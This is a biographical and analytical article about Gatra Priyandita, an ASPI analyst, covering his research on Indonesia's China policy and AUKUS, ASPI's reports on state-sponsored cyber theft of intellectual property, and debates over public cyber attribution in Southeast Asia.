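# Gatra Priyandita: career and views on cyber security and AI policy in Southeast Asia

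## Education, career and research on Indonesian foreign policy

Gatra Priyandita is an Indonesian political scientist at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. He specialises in the foreign policy and security of Southeast Asia and in the cyber politics of emerging economies (middle-income countries with growing knowledge industries, such as India, Brazil and Indonesia). At ASPI he has led a project on state-sponsored theft of business secrets, and he has also written about military and police use of artificial intelligence. He studied diplomacy before he moved into cyber security. His doctorate was on Indonesia's response to the rise of China, as are several of his shorter pieces.

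### Education and posts

Priyandita earned a Bachelor of Asia-Pacific Security with honours from the Australian National University (ANU) in 2014. As a student, he argued that young people should have a say in decisions made by governments and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He also wrote about university deregulation in Australia for the Open Government Partnership, an international initiative on transparent government.

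Before his doctorate, Gatra Priyandita was a research intern at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Jakarta, and a research assistant at the Institute of Southeast Asia at Jinan University in China. Policy Forum's profile of him lists both posts without dates. He then returned to ANU, where the historian Robert Cribb supervised his thesis. He was still a doctoral candidate in November 2021, and the university library dates the finished thesis to 2022. Policy Forum describes him as both a doctoral candidate and an ASPI analyst, so ASPI had hired him before he finished the thesis.

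By May 2022 Gatra Priyandita had his doctorate and was leading the research on stolen intellectual property at ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre, later renamed the Cyber, Technology and Security Program. He was also a non-resident WSD-Handa fellow at the Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu. According to its profile of him, he used the fellowship to continue his work on China-Indonesia relations, and on 25 May 2022 he presented a project there on Indonesia's China strategy since the Cold War. The fellowship has since ended. By 2023 he had become a visiting fellow at ANU's Department of Political and Social Change, alongside his job at ASPI.

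Gatra Priyandita was an analyst in 2023. A February 2025 report lists him as a senior analyst, so he seems to have been promoted between those dates. His profile on Fulcrum, the commentary site of a Singapore research institute, also gives the senior title. His Australian National University profile still lists him as an analyst, but it is undated and probably old.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, also lists him in a profile, again without a date, as co-lead for the Indo-Pacific in its Global Partnership for Responsible Cyber Behaviour. Members of this network compare how different countries understand responsible conduct in cyberspace, with the aim of developing a global policy framework.

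The usual reference point for such work is a set of eleven voluntary, non-binding norms that government experts agreed on through the United Nations in 2015. Under them, for example, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. Each government has to work out for itself what following the norms involves. ASEAN's members endorsed them in principle in 2018.

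### ASPI and its funding

The Australian Government set up ASPI in 2001 to provide advice on defence and strategy from outside the public service, and owns it outright. The Minister for Defence appoints its governing council, including one member nominated by the Leader of the Opposition. In ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025), the institute's chair and executive director describe the Department of Defence as a crucial source of funding. Other Australian agencies, foreign governments and corporate sponsors also contribute, largely through research and project grants.

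Peter Varghese, who reviewed government funding of strategic policy work in 2024, recommended that some think tanks, including the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), compete for grants from 2027 instead of receiving direct operating funding. He also proposed placing a Defence Department observer on ASPI's council. The government agreed to stop funding the institute's Washington office when the existing contracts ended in mid-2025.

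ASPI says its mix of funders safeguards its independence. But the Australian government owns ASPI and has its own disputes with Beijing, which readers of Priyandita's work on China may reasonably bear in mind. His writing on Indonesia, however, hardly argues Australia's case, and some of it explains at length why Jakarta does not share Australia's view of the region.

### The thesis on Indonesia and China

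In *Between Honey and Poison*, Priyandita (2022) examined Indonesian policy towards China from 1990, when the two countries restored diplomatic relations, until 2016. He used interviews with members of Indonesia's elite, government documents and archives. He challenged neorealism, a theory of international relations in which states respond above all to the distribution of power. Under a simple version of that theory, a weaker state facing a rising neighbour should arm itself or seek allies.

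Priyandita found that Indonesian decisions depended on what policymakers believed China's rise would bring, not on calculations of this kind. Policymakers disagreed about what it would bring because they disagreed on a more basic question, where Indonesia's greatest sources of insecurity lay. The debate reflected a persistent sense that the state was too weak to cope with its own problems of governance, security and economic development. Policymakers were unsure what China's growing capacity would mean strategically, but they had strong economic and political reasons to stay on good terms with China.

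The result was a mix of measures that Priyandita groups as engagement, dominance-denial and indirect balancing. Engagement covers trade, investment and regular diplomacy. Dominance-denial, in the literature on hedging by smaller states, means working to prevent any one power from controlling the region, typically by drawing in other powers. Indirect balancing means building up one's own forces and defence partnerships without naming an enemy. Successive governments gave these measures different weight, but in Priyandita's account the combination remained the basis of policy throughout the period. Its purpose was to give Indonesia time to condition China's behaviour to suit Indonesian interests, while using Chinese growth for economic gain and diplomatic leverage.

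A strategy of buying time can be hard to distinguish from indecision, because an elite that cannot agree about China would also produce mixed measures. The same mixture persisted for 26 years, which supports Priyandita's reading but does not rule out indecision or show that the conditioning worked.

### Chinese investment and technology in Indonesian politics

Priyandita's thesis is about elites, but in shorter pieces from his years as a doctoral candidate he looked at how voters respond to the Chinese presence. *Chinese investment & workers in Indonesia's upcoming elections*, a two-page bulletin for the East-West Center in Honolulu, observes that arguments over Chinese labour were not new but had only recently become an important election issue. It links this to the alignment of labour unions with the presidential candidates, which made the issue unlikely to fade before the 2019 vote. It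 also notes that the Chinese premier, Li Keqiang, promised in Jakarta in May 2018 to encourage Chinese companies to hire mostly Indonesians. This was apparently the first time Li had spoken publicly about the matter in Southeast Asia, and a sign that Beijing was learning about local sensitivities.

In November 2018 Priyandita wrote about the election again, in East Asia Forum, an online journal based at ANU. His article, *Belt and Road investment under fire in Indonesia's presidential elections*, covered criticism of China's overseas infrastructure programme during the campaign.

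*Localization and China's Tech Success in Indonesia* (Priyandita, van der Kley and Herscovitch, 2022), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, examines the telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE. Indonesians on average distrust China and many Chinese firms, some of which have faced protests over local jobs. Yet Huawei, and to a lesser extent ZTE, have won acceptance as trusted providers of cyber security. Priyandita and colleagues found no broad coalition against Chinese equipment in critical telecommunications networks, and they attribute the firms' success to localisation, meaning adaptation to the Indonesian setting. This fits the thesis fairly well, since suspicion of China as a power did not determine what Indonesians would accept from it.

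Priyandita has been less satisfied with how Jakarta handles the technology rivalry between the United States and China. In an article with M. Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, summarised in NYSEAN's *Navigating US-China Technology Competition*, he warned of disruption to trade, foreign investment and national security, and noted that Indonesia had no strategic measures to reduce these risks. In a newspaper article, *Indonesia needs a tech council to navigate the digital future*, Priyandita and Santoso (2025) called for such a council and complained that economic pragmatism and development needs have dictated Indonesia's dealings with other countries on technology, from buying equipment to acquiring know-how.

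Outside ASPI, Priyandita publishes in several outlets but not often in any one of them. According to an earlier Pacific Forum profile, he has written articles for East Asia Forum, The Diplomat and The Jakarta Post. He also has an author page at New Mandala, an ANU site on Southeast Asian politics. Fulcrum lists two articles by him, and his Lowy Institute contributor page lists only one, on Indonesia and AUKUS.

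### Indonesia, Australia and AUKUS

Under AUKUS, a defence arrangement with the United Kingdom and the United States, Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Indonesia objected in 2021, citing regional security and the risk of nuclear proliferation, and President Joko Widodo reportedly pressed these concerns with the Australian prime minister, Scott Morrison. On 8 November 2021, while Australia's foreign minister was touring Southeast Asia to ease concerns, Priyandita and Benjamin Herscovitch, a research fellow at ANU, argued on the Lowy Institute's site that the submarines were only the visible part of a much older disagreement.

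They wrote that both countries want the United States to stay engaged in the region because its presence discourages the use of force. But Australia wants the United States to lead, and has tied its security to that outcome. Officials in Jakarta are as wary of Washington as they are of Beijing. They see the United States at best as a necessary counterweight and at worst as a great power that exploits smaller states.

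Priyandita and Herscovitch trace this distrust to experience. The United States supported rebellions in Sumatra and Sulawesi in the 1950s, and American and British agencies were implicated in the purges of 1965–66, which may have killed more than a million people. Shared anti-communism later brought the United States closer to President Suharto's authoritarian government, but during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 Indonesia came under heavy pressure to carry out political and economic reforms in exchange for loans. After Suharto fell, Indonesia set out to depend less on the United States and its allies and to spread its trade, investment and military ties more widely.

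Indonesia has preferred to enmesh the large powers in institutions built around ASEAN, where it hopes to gain from peaceful competition between them. Small security groupings such as AUKUS work against this approach. Australian reassurance could therefore do little, because Indonesia objected to more than the submarines themselves.

The article acknowledges weaknesses in the Indonesian approach. ASEAN diplomacy had not stopped China from using coercion in the South China Sea, and Chinese ships were surveying waters that Indonesia claims as part of its exclusive economic zone when the three governments announced AUKUS. Jakarta also had no evident answer to the growth of China's armed forces. These points also bear on the thesis, because if the aim was to buy time to change Chinese behaviour, it had achieved little at sea five years after the end of the period he studied.

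### What Southeast Asian officials worry about

Two years later Priyandita took part in a study that asked officials across the region similar questions, published as *Southeast Asia's Security Landscape* (Yaacob, Priyandita and Laksmi 2023), an occasional paper of the Australian Army Research Centre. It drew on defence documents and interviews with 41 officials, most of them conducted between February 2021 and March 2022. The interviews covered nine of ASEAN's then ten members, leaving out Myanmar because of the turmoil after its 2021 coup. The Army funded the work, although the paper includes the usual disclaimer that its views are the authors' own.

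When the researchers asked for a ranking of regional dangers, most respondents put rivalry between the great powers above both maritime boundary disputes and threats from China. They feared losing room for manoeuvre and seeing this rivalry spill over into their economies or domestic politics. One Cambodian official recalled that more than a million people had died the last time the country supported a great power. Respondents from Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Vietnam still regarded China as a revisionist power at sea and the United States as a necessary check.

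Cambodian and Thai officials were the most critical of AUKUS, which they considered an overreaction. Respondents were also divided on American "freedom of navigation" operations, in which warships sail through contested waters to assert a right of passage. Some thought them necessary, while others feared an accidental clash.

The respondents considered internal threats the most pressing, namely separatism, terrorism and transnational crime. Almost all of them named illegal fishing as the main problem at sea. It costs Indonesia alone an estimated US$3 billion a year. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, Yaacob stressed that many disputes have little to do with China. Indonesian planners, for instance, worry about the Ambalat Sea near Borneo, where Indonesian and Malaysian naval vessels collided in 2005.

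Yaacob and colleagues concluded that disagreement over China need not prevent closer security ties with Australia, provided that Canberra does not present every offer as a move against Beijing. They recommended more training, including in digital forensics; help with surveillance at sea, with provision for maintaining donated equipment; and regular exchanges of intelligence with Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines. They also saw room for joint work on disaster relief and peacekeeping, which are less politically sensitive.

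The findings give wider support to the 2021 article, but that support is not wholly independent because Priyandita worked on both. The sample is also small for individual countries, with only one respondent cited for Laos. Elite opinion also changes quickly. In the annual surveys by Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute that the paper reproduces, 52 per cent of Indonesian respondents in 2020 thought ASEAN should side with China if it had to choose. A year later 64 per cent preferred the United States, and by 2023 a narrow majority favoured China again. These swings are consistent with Priyandita's claim that the meaning of China's rise remains contested in Jakarta.

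The officials acknowledged state-sponsored hacking as a threat but took care not to blame any particular actor. Security companies, by contrast, had attributed at least 35 cyber operations against Southeast Asian targets since 2015 to groups with alleged Chinese state backing. Yaacob and colleagues thought the officials were cautious partly because many governments in the region lack the skills and equipment to trace an attack to its source. They thought political unwillingness might also play a part.

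## Research on state-sponsored theft of business secrets, 2022–2025

Much of Priyandita's work at ASPI has dealt with what ASPI calls economic cyber-espionage, which is state-sponsored hacking to steal intellectual property (IP) and other confidential business information for commercial gain. IP is legally protected knowledge such as patents, designs and trade secrets.

### The 2015 commitments

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that neither the United States nor China would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Two months later, in Antalya, Turkey, G20 leaders adopted nearly the same wording for all countries. The G20 commitment supplemented that year's UN cyber norms.

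Whether state hacking breaches the commitment depends on its purpose. A government can break into a foreign aircraft maker to learn what its fighters can do without breaching the commitment, but not to pass the company's designs to a domestic competitor. Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025), in *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, regard this distinction between commercial and national-security hacking as a critical advance. They also suggest that Obama and Xi did not state it clearly enough, which may help to explain why the agreement failed. The principle is simple but hard to apply, because many technologies have both military and commercial uses and outsiders rarely see where stolen files end up.

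The two governments also started from different positions. American law has treated the theft of trade secrets for a foreign power as a distinct crime since 1996. Chinese law has no equivalent and deals with such acts under rules on unfair competition, trade secrets and cyber security. Before the summit, the US intelligence community said it did not collect information to benefit American companies. Beijing gave no such assurance. It says it opposes all cyberattacks and that American accusations are baseless. Washington had indicted Chinese military officers in 2014 and was reportedly preparing sanctions in August 2015, so Xi had an immediate reason to reach an agreement.

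Priyandita and Hogeveen conclude that the 2015 promise failed. They point to rising trade barriers and worsening relations between Washington and Beijing, and suggest that China may never have meant to comply for long. In that case, Beijing would have used the agreement to remove corruption from its army and make its hacking more sophisticated and harder to notice, so a fall in reported cases after 2015 might not mean that theft declined.

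### The project and its first report

Priyandita and Bart Hogeveen, the deputy director of ASPI's cyber programme, led the project that produced three reports on the subject. According to ASPI's *About the Project*, the US State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy funded the project from 2021 to 2024. US embassy staff also supported the work. ASPI describes the 2025 preparedness report as its own independent assessment and attributes its views to the authors alone.

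The funder still has a stake in the subject. The United States helped create the 2015 norm and is China's main accuser, and the report recommends that Washington and its partners keep raising awareness of the threat by sharing intelligence. This does not make the statistics wrong, and they rest largely on a database that anyone can download.

Priyandita, Hogeveen and Ben Stevens wrote the first report, ASPI's *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (2022). They used public records of incidents, and ASPI's charts cite the Cyber Operations Tracker, a database of publicly known state-sponsored incidents since 2005 kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. ASPI summarised the findings in *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*, published on its commentary site, The Strategist. Around 40 state-sponsored espionage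 operations became publicly known between 2014 and 2016, and hundreds more did afterwards. From 2017, campaigns against private-sector targets made up a noticeable share. Most cases still occurred in advanced economies, but companies in Asia and the Middle East were being targeted more often as they grew richer, more innovative and more closely tied to global supply chains.

ASPI asked the G20 to reaffirm its 2015 commitment and produce concrete guidance on carrying it out. It also wanted governments to estimate what IP theft costs their economies, and to identify and protect the industries most exposed. A related briefing note for G20 leaders, *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations’ prosperity*, called for a working group on the problem.

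In the same year, Priyandita wrote a commentary for a Southeast Asian audience, *Southeast Asia Should Confront Threat of Economic Espionage*, published by Fulcrum. Bronze Mohawk, a hacking group with links to Chinese state entities, breached companies and universities in Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia between 2011 and 2018 to steal chemical formulas, sensitive technology and trade secrets. Another group, Mofang, attacked firms in Myanmar that competed directly with Chinese ones. Priyandita thought that hackers might be targeting some Southeast Asian companies to reach bigger customers in advanced economies.

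He advised governments in the region to respond in stages, starting with a diplomatic protest and frank bilateral talks. If the hacking continued, he advised them to seek support in multilateral forums. This is a demanding approach for governments that, by his own account elsewhere, prefer not to take sides between the great powers. He also wanted better cyber security and firmer enforcement of IP law at home, because he expected diplomacy to achieve little without them.

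### What the figures measure

ASPI and its researchers have given different figures for the growth of economic cyber-espionage. When the first report came out, ASPI wrote that it had tripled between 2017 and 2022. Priyandita and Hogeveen later gave the report's finding as a tripling since 2015, and elsewhere in the same text they wrote that theft had quadrupled between 2015 and 2023. The figure in a 2023 policy brief for the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, is a fourfold increase by 2022. In The Strategist's *Economic cyber-espionage* (2025), ASPI applied the fourfold figure to operations against private firms.

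These statements differ in their starting year, their final year and what they count. The starting year matters a great deal because ASPI also believes that the G20 agreement brought a temporary dip, and any count that begins in a dip will show a steeper rise. In his Fulcrum commentary, Priyandita counted 300 intrusions affecting private firms, 229 of them since 2016, from what he called a cursory review of the tracker. That is roughly a fivefold increase in the yearly average, but it compares about six years with the previous eleven.

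A more serious problem is that the tracker includes operations with no commercial purpose, such as spying on governments. ASPI's chart of the increase, in The Strategist's *Combating the cyber heists that are costing the global economy*, shows all reported state-sponsored cyber operations from 2009 to 2022. ASPI acknowledged in its summary of the first report that not all the cases were likely to be economic espionage. The data therefore support the claim that reported state hacking has risen sharply, but they do not establish that theft of IP for commercial gain has tripled or quadrupled.

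Even the rise in state hacking is uncertain. In *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*, which introduced the database, Segal warned that it is hard to tell whether attacks are increasing or companies and governments are detecting more of them. Governments also began to accuse one another publicly much more often from about 2014, which alone would raise the count. The compilers assembled the early years from existing lists and then added cases every quarter as they became public, so a long campaign may enter the record years after it began. In *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*, for example, Segal and Fendorf describe the additions for late 2022 as incidents made public in those three months.

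ASPI responds that the true scale of theft is probably larger than recorded, because these operations are secret and victims may not notice or disclose a loss for years. This is a reasonable point about the total, but it is little help in judging the trend, since better detection could raise the count even if the amount of theft stayed the same.

Priyandita and Hogeveen write that the number of state-sponsored incidents that hit private targets in Latin America, the Middle East, South Asia and Southeast Asia rose from 40 per cent in 2014 to almost 60 per cent in 2020. These figures are shares of a worldwide total, not counts of incidents, so they could have risen because cases elsewhere fell.

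In its summary of the same work, ASPI wrote that incidents affecting and targeting private entities in Southeast Asia rose from 3.6 per cent in 2014 to 15.4 per cent in 2020. Its chart for those two years shows the geographic spread of state-sponsored operations affecting private entities, based on the tracker. The percentages are therefore Southeast Asia's share of the recorded world total in each year. They do not measure the proportion of Southeast Asian companies attacked or how quickly attacks there increased, and they are not limited to IP theft.

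It is also doubtful that the chart counts operations. ASPI more likely counted victims or affected countries, so one operation could appear many times. In 2014 Southeast Asia had 3.6 per cent of the total and South Asia 6.4 per cent. If these are rounded shares of whole numbers, the total must be at least 110, yet ASPI counted only about 40 operations in the three years from 2014 to 2016. Priyandita and Hogeveen's caption for a similar chart also refers to the number of private entities affected.

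A single large campaign could then shift a region's share considerably. *Indonesia*, an online country profile by Putri, Heryanto and colleagues, lists a 2020–2021 campaign by APT41, a hacking group with alleged links to the Chinese state. The campaign affected 29 economies, six of them in Southeast Asia, so under such a method it could supply six Southeast Asian entries.

ASPI has also drawn different conclusions from these data. In 2022 it wrote that most cases occurred in advanced economies, and in 2023 that private enterprises there were still the largest targets. In 2025 it wrote that the advanced economies' 60 per cent share in 2014 had "reversed" by 2020, and that emerging economies now faced most campaigns. Different groupings or units might explain this. Until ASPI clarifies the difference, it is safer to say that emerging economies make up a growing part of the record than that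 they make up most of it.

Motive is even harder to establish. ASPI noted in 2023 that investigators may be confident that a skilled group took data but not know whether it worked for a state or whether the data reached a competing firm. APT41, for example, has carried out state-sponsored operations that fit China's industrial plans and has also attacked video-game companies for its own profit.

Estimates of cost have drawn more open criticism than the counts. Priyandita's commentary cites US losses of up to US$600 billion a year in a discussion of state-sponsored theft, but ASPI elsewhere gives the same figure as the cost of IP theft in general. In its summary of the first report, ASPI complained that Australia had no estimate of its own. The government has since obtained one. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage*, written for ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency,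 puts the cost in 2023–24 at A$12.5 billion or more. The total includes prevention and response as well as direct losses.

Austin (2026), a specialist on Chinese cyber policy at the University of Technology Sydney, found that estimate unconvincing. He was criticising the government's study, but his objections also apply to ASPI's reports. He wanted cases graded by seriousness and at least one compelling example, such as the bankruptcy of a nationally important firm. He also wanted evidence of how a foreign state turns stolen designs into products, since blueprints alone leave out much of what a manufacturer needs to know. The direct losses he considered came to about A$2.8 billion. He gives this as just over 0.001 per cent of Australia's GDP, but his figures work out at about 0.1 per cent. According to the study, its estimates are conservative, and countering espionage may have prevented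 tens of billions of dollars in further costs. A loss of 0.1 per cent of GDP is still small for a national economy, though it could ruin the firms that bear it.

### The preparedness of 11 emerging economies

In the second report, which ASPI published in February 2025, Priyandita and Hogeveen examined how well 11 countries could cope with such theft. They compared two factors that make a country an attractive target with two that make it harder to steal from.

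To assess risk, they looked first at the knowledge economy, including its skilled workforce, telecommunications, state support for innovation and research institutions. They then looked at foreign relations, because a country with close trade and research ties to the United States, China or other advanced economies has more worth stealing and offers more ways to reach it. To assess preparedness, they examined how well the state protects IP, how well society understands its value, and the state's capacity to regulate cyberspace and enforce the law there.

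The combination gives one of three labels. A "highly vulnerable" country faces increased risk, lacks adequate preparation, or both. A "moderately vulnerable" country faces less risk, is better prepared to respond, or both. An "alert" country is not currently a target or has sufficient defences for its current level of risk. Specialists on each country wrote the profiles behind the ratings, and Priyandita co-wrote only the one on Indonesia.

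| Country | Rating | Main grounds | Authors of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Highly vulnerable | Very large research output; overlapping cyber agencies | Teesta Prakash and Urmika Deb |
| Mexico | Highly vulnerable | Growing knowledge economy; weak enforcement | Juan Manuel Aguilar |
| Brazil | Highly vulnerable | Strong agricultural and energy research; under-resourced enforcement | Danielle Jacon Ayres Pinto |
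| Indonesia | Highly vulnerable | Rising foreign investment in technology; under-resourced cyber agency | Treviliana Putri, Janitra Heryanto, Perdana Karim and Gatra Priyandita |
| Malaysia | Moderately vulnerable | Likeliest target of the 11; best prepared | Farlina Said and Ben Stevens |
| Argentina | Moderately vulnerable | Thriving IT and agriculture; inconsistent cyber policy | Maria Pilar Llorens |
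| Philippines | Moderately vulnerable | Frequent target of state hackers; too few skilled staff | Mark Manantan |
| Thailand | Moderately vulnerable | Expanding digital economy; low awareness of IP | Jessada Burinsuchat |
| Vietnam | Moderately vulnerable | Growing research hub; weak culture of IP protection | Nguyen The Phuong |
| Colombia | Alert | Modest knowledge economy and modest defences | Johan Caldas |
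| Peru | Alert | Modest knowledge economy and weak enforcement | Maria Angelica Castillo |

Priyandita and Hogeveen consider Malaysia's knowledge economy the most likely of the 11 to attract economic cyber-espionage. Malaysia spends about 1.06 per cent of GDP on research and development, compared with 0.24 per cent in Indonesia, and has an important place in global electronics supply chains. It would deserve the worst rating on risk alone.

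Malaysia's defences bring its rating down to moderate. Said and Stevens describe specialised IP and cyber courts, comprehensive legislation and a national cyber agency. Malaysia was the only country of the 11 whose cyber security strategy covered the protection of innovation or IP, a concern it had recognised by 2006. Priyandita and Hogeveen caution that Malaysia has prepared more for criminals than for states. Its government tends to put economic interests first when dealing with China, and overlapping agencies make it easier for incidents to go unreported.

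Indonesia is a less obvious target, but its digital economy is growing and Chinese and Japanese firms compete hard for its strategic contracts. Putri and colleagues found that its national cyber agency lacked money and strong legal standing. A general cyber security bill had been in draft since 2019. Only about 70,000 of the country's 64 million small and medium-sized enterprises had registered any IP, mostly trademarks. The authors considered corruption the biggest obstacle to enforcing the law. Indonesia was rated worse than Malaysia because its defences were weak, although its risk was moderate and Malaysia's was higher.

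The ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. Priyandita and Hogeveen give no weights for the four factors and no thresholds between the labels, and the phrase "or both" allows very different countries to share a rating. Some profiles do not quite fit their labels. For example, Manantan calls the Philippines "highly susceptible" to IP theft, yet it is rated moderately vulnerable. Priyandita and Hogeveen also cite the US Trade Representative's watch lists, which included nine of the 11 countries in 2023, as evidence of weak protection. Those lists reflect complaints about market access as well as IP law, so they are an imperfect guide to whether a country can stop a foreign hacker.

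The findings on shared weaknesses are more persuasive than the ranking. None of the 11 governments had attributed a case of economic cyber-espionage or successfully prosecuted one. All had laws that let companies seek redress for IP theft, but these covered only infringements within their own jurisdiction, and few made the theft of trade secrets a crime. Only India explicitly considered the security implications of economic engagement with China. Indonesia, India and Brazil had each held the G20 presidency without putting economic cyber-espionage on the agenda.

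Priyandita and Hogeveen want emerging economies to take over leadership of the debate from Washington and Beijing, and they name Brazil, India and Malaysia as the best placed to do so. They also ask the G20 economies to invest together in early-warning tools that would help poorer governments decide which threats to deal with first.

### Protective measures

ASPI released the third report, on government practices, together with the second. According to ASPI's *Insights*, the third report starts from the premise that governments impose strict security standards on their own agencies and on critical infrastructure such as power grids, but seldom on the IP-intensive industries that account for most growth and innovation. It offers examples from several countries and a checklist for policymakers.

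The most prominent example came in October 2023, when the heads of the Five Eyes' main security and intelligence agencies appeared in public in Silicon Valley and called China an unprecedented threat to innovation. The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year later the partners began a public campaign, Secure Innovation, similar to efforts by European and Japanese governments.

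Companies, laboratories and universities are the first to face an intrusion. Priyandita discussed the problem from their perspective in "Hacking for Cash", a podcast series listed in ASPI's *Defending against cyber-enabled IP theft*. In one episode he spoke to two analysts from MITRE, an American non-profit research company, about the groups behind espionage campaigns and how those groups choose their targets. In another he spoke to the heads of information security at two Sydney universities about protecting research data.

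In 2025, ASPI recommended above all that governments concentrate on prevention, because once a competitor has a company's secret, the company cannot recover it or the money spent on the research. ASPI called on governments to set security standards for the whole innovation sector and strengthen enforcement at home. It also urged them to raise the subject again at the World Trade Organization, the UN General Assembly and ministerial meetings of ASEAN and the Quad, a grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. The domestic measures look more achievable, since a government can tighten security at its own universities without accusing anyone.

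## Views on cyber security policy in Southeast Asia, 2024–2025

Since 2024, Priyandita has written about how Southeast Asian governments decide whether to disclose that foreign hackers are in their networks, and whether to name the state behind them. Another subject is Indonesia's cyber defences, in which the armed forces want a larger role.

The Strategist has also published two articles on the regional question, in March 2024 and September 2025. Whether Priyandita wrote them is unconfirmed. He linked to the second in a signed 2026 commentary but did not present it as his own. The articles therefore reflect the debate at ASPI, but not necessarily his opinions.

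### Australia, ASEAN and the cyber norms

*The cyber conversation missing from the Special Australia-ASEAN Summit* (The Strategist, 2024) criticised the joint declaration from a leaders' meeting in Melbourne for hardly mentioning cyber security. The declaration's only reference was to a defence working group that Australia and Cambodia would co-chair until 2027. Australia signed separate cyber agreements with Malaysia and the Philippines, but the article argued that ASEAN's members as a group showed little interest in the subject.

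Priyandita wanted governments to work with experts on putting the UN cyber norms into practice, and then to promote them in forums such as the East Asia Summit. Existing expert meetings were mostly ad hoc, so Priyandita proposed permanent "Track 1.5" talks, which bring officials together with academics, companies and civil society. Participants would examine how states already apply the norms and build up a record of their practice. Priyandita thought the talks should include officials from outside foreign ministries, because other agencies run cyber defence and respond to incidents.

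Australia was also one of the few ASEAN partners without a formal place at the annual meeting of the region's digital ministers. As a result, joint statements left out the training that Australia paid for. Priyandita suggested that Australia seek a larger role there, pool its training money with countries such as Singapore and Japan, and start by helping the Philippines.

The complaint about the declaration is the weakest part of the article. Australia and ASEAN already held cyber policy talks every two years, and the writer conceded that some readers would think such work mattered more than words in a communiqué. The writer replied that past efforts could fail without attention from leaders, but the article gives no example of a programme that had failed for this reason. The proposal on norms was better timed, as ASEAN finished a checklist for implementing them later that year.

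Priyandita's own research suggests that such a checklist will not quickly make governments more open. Through RUSI's partnership on responsible cyber behaviour, he worked with Louise Marie Hurel, a research fellow at the institute, on *Responsible cyber behaviour in the Indo-Pacific* (January 2025), a report with views from Cambodia, Fiji, India, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Taiwan. They found that domestic policies and operations lacked agreed standards that would give "responsibility" a practical meaning. They thought most governments in the region were unlikely to become more transparent of their own accord, and that officials would instead cite sovereignty, non-interference and the need to build up their capabilities first.

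### Silence about Chinese hacking

In 2025 Google disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign against diplomats, mostly in Southeast Asia, and confirmed that about two dozen officials and staff had downloaded malware. Google attributed the campaign to a group it calls UNC6384, which has links to Mustang Panda, a Chinese hacking group active since at least 2012. The governments concerned did not respond publicly.

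The Strategist's *Silence as strategy* (2025) gives three reasons why Southeast Asian governments are reluctant to publicly blame other states for cyber espionage. First, few have the intelligence needed to prove who ordered an operation, and they are wary of relying on security companies that have a commercial interest. Second, espionage rarely causes a crisis, so leaders see little reason to escalate unless hackers disable a power grid or expose a mass of personal data. Third, accusing China, an indispensable trade and investment partner, could bring retaliation that outweighs any benefit.

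Priyandita accepts that silence about state-sponsored hacking may keep relations calm in the short term, but considers it dangerous in the long term. Few Southeast Asian governments other than Singapore's and Malaysia's regularly warn the public about such hacking. Companies and civil society therefore know too little to help with national defence, and governments themselves may underestimate the threat and spend too little on countering it.

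Southeast Asian governments have good reasons, besides fear of China, not to publicly name states they suspect of cyber attacks. Zhang and Creemers (2025), in *Southeast Asian Perspectives on Cybersecurity*, report that experts in the region often doubt whether public attribution works. A decade of American accusations has not reduced state-sponsored attacks on the United States and its allies. Many in the region also suspect that Western governments use attribution to recruit countries against Beijing, so a non-aligned state that joined in would lose some of its neutrality. A government that stays silent in public can still raise the matter privately with the suspected state.

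Most governments in the region could not make a well-supported accusation even if they wanted to. In June 2024 the Philippine technology department blamed a Chinese hacking group for attacks on coast guard websites. Zhang and Creemers note that the department offered little of the technical evidence Western governments usually publish, and that it was unclear whether it had consulted the foreign ministry. A government that names the wrong culprit risks humiliation as well as retaliation.

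Zhang and Creemers interviewed researchers from the region and European policymakers, so their account of what Southeast Asian officials think is second-hand. But it matches the caution Yaacob and colleagues found when they interviewed officials directly. RUSI's *Public Cyber Attribution in the Global South* reports similar doubts among participants in workshops RUSI held in December 2025. They thought that attribution has consequences for attackers only when sanctions, indictments or other penalties accompany it, and that the countries they discussed do not yet use these. The paper does not identify speakers, so none of its views can be assigned to Priyandita.

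*Silence as strategy* answers only part of this case. It acknowledges the lack of evidence and the risk of retaliation, but does not address the objection that naming a state changes little. Nor does it compare countries to show that more outspoken ones are better protected. It also misreads ASPI's figure of 3.6 per cent, a regional share of recorded cases, as the proportion of the world's companies and universities that hackers targeted.

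The argument for telling the public more is sound, but governments can do this without accusing Beijing. The harm the writer describes comes mainly from a lack of warnings, and a government can warn hotels, ministries and companies by explaining how an intrusion works and how to stop it. According to the article, Indonesia and Malaysia already publish technical reports that trace attacks to particular infrastructure but do not identify a sponsor.

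Singapore has tried something in between. On 18 July 2025 its national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. Security specialists link the group to China, but Shanmugam declined the next day to discuss whom it worked for. The Chinese embassy complained to Singaporean newspapers rather than directly to the government. In RUSI's *What Singapore's First Public Cyber Attribution Tells Us*, Hurel calls this ambiguity a strategy in its own right, one that showed Singapore took the threat seriously and left both sides room to avoid a quarrel. She cautions against assuming that Singapore will name groups more often or is moving towards naming states.

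### Priyandita's proposal for shared attribution

Priyandita set out his own position in August 2026 in *After the Checklist*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a Seoul-based group of former officials and experts. Priyandita (2026) praises ASEAN's checklist as a practical tool but warns that it could become an annual box-ticking exercise. National cyber agencies may know the norms well while defence ministries, telecommunications regulators and power grid operators do not. More seriously, ASEAN has no shared process for deciding when a state has broken a norm and no agreed response to a breach.

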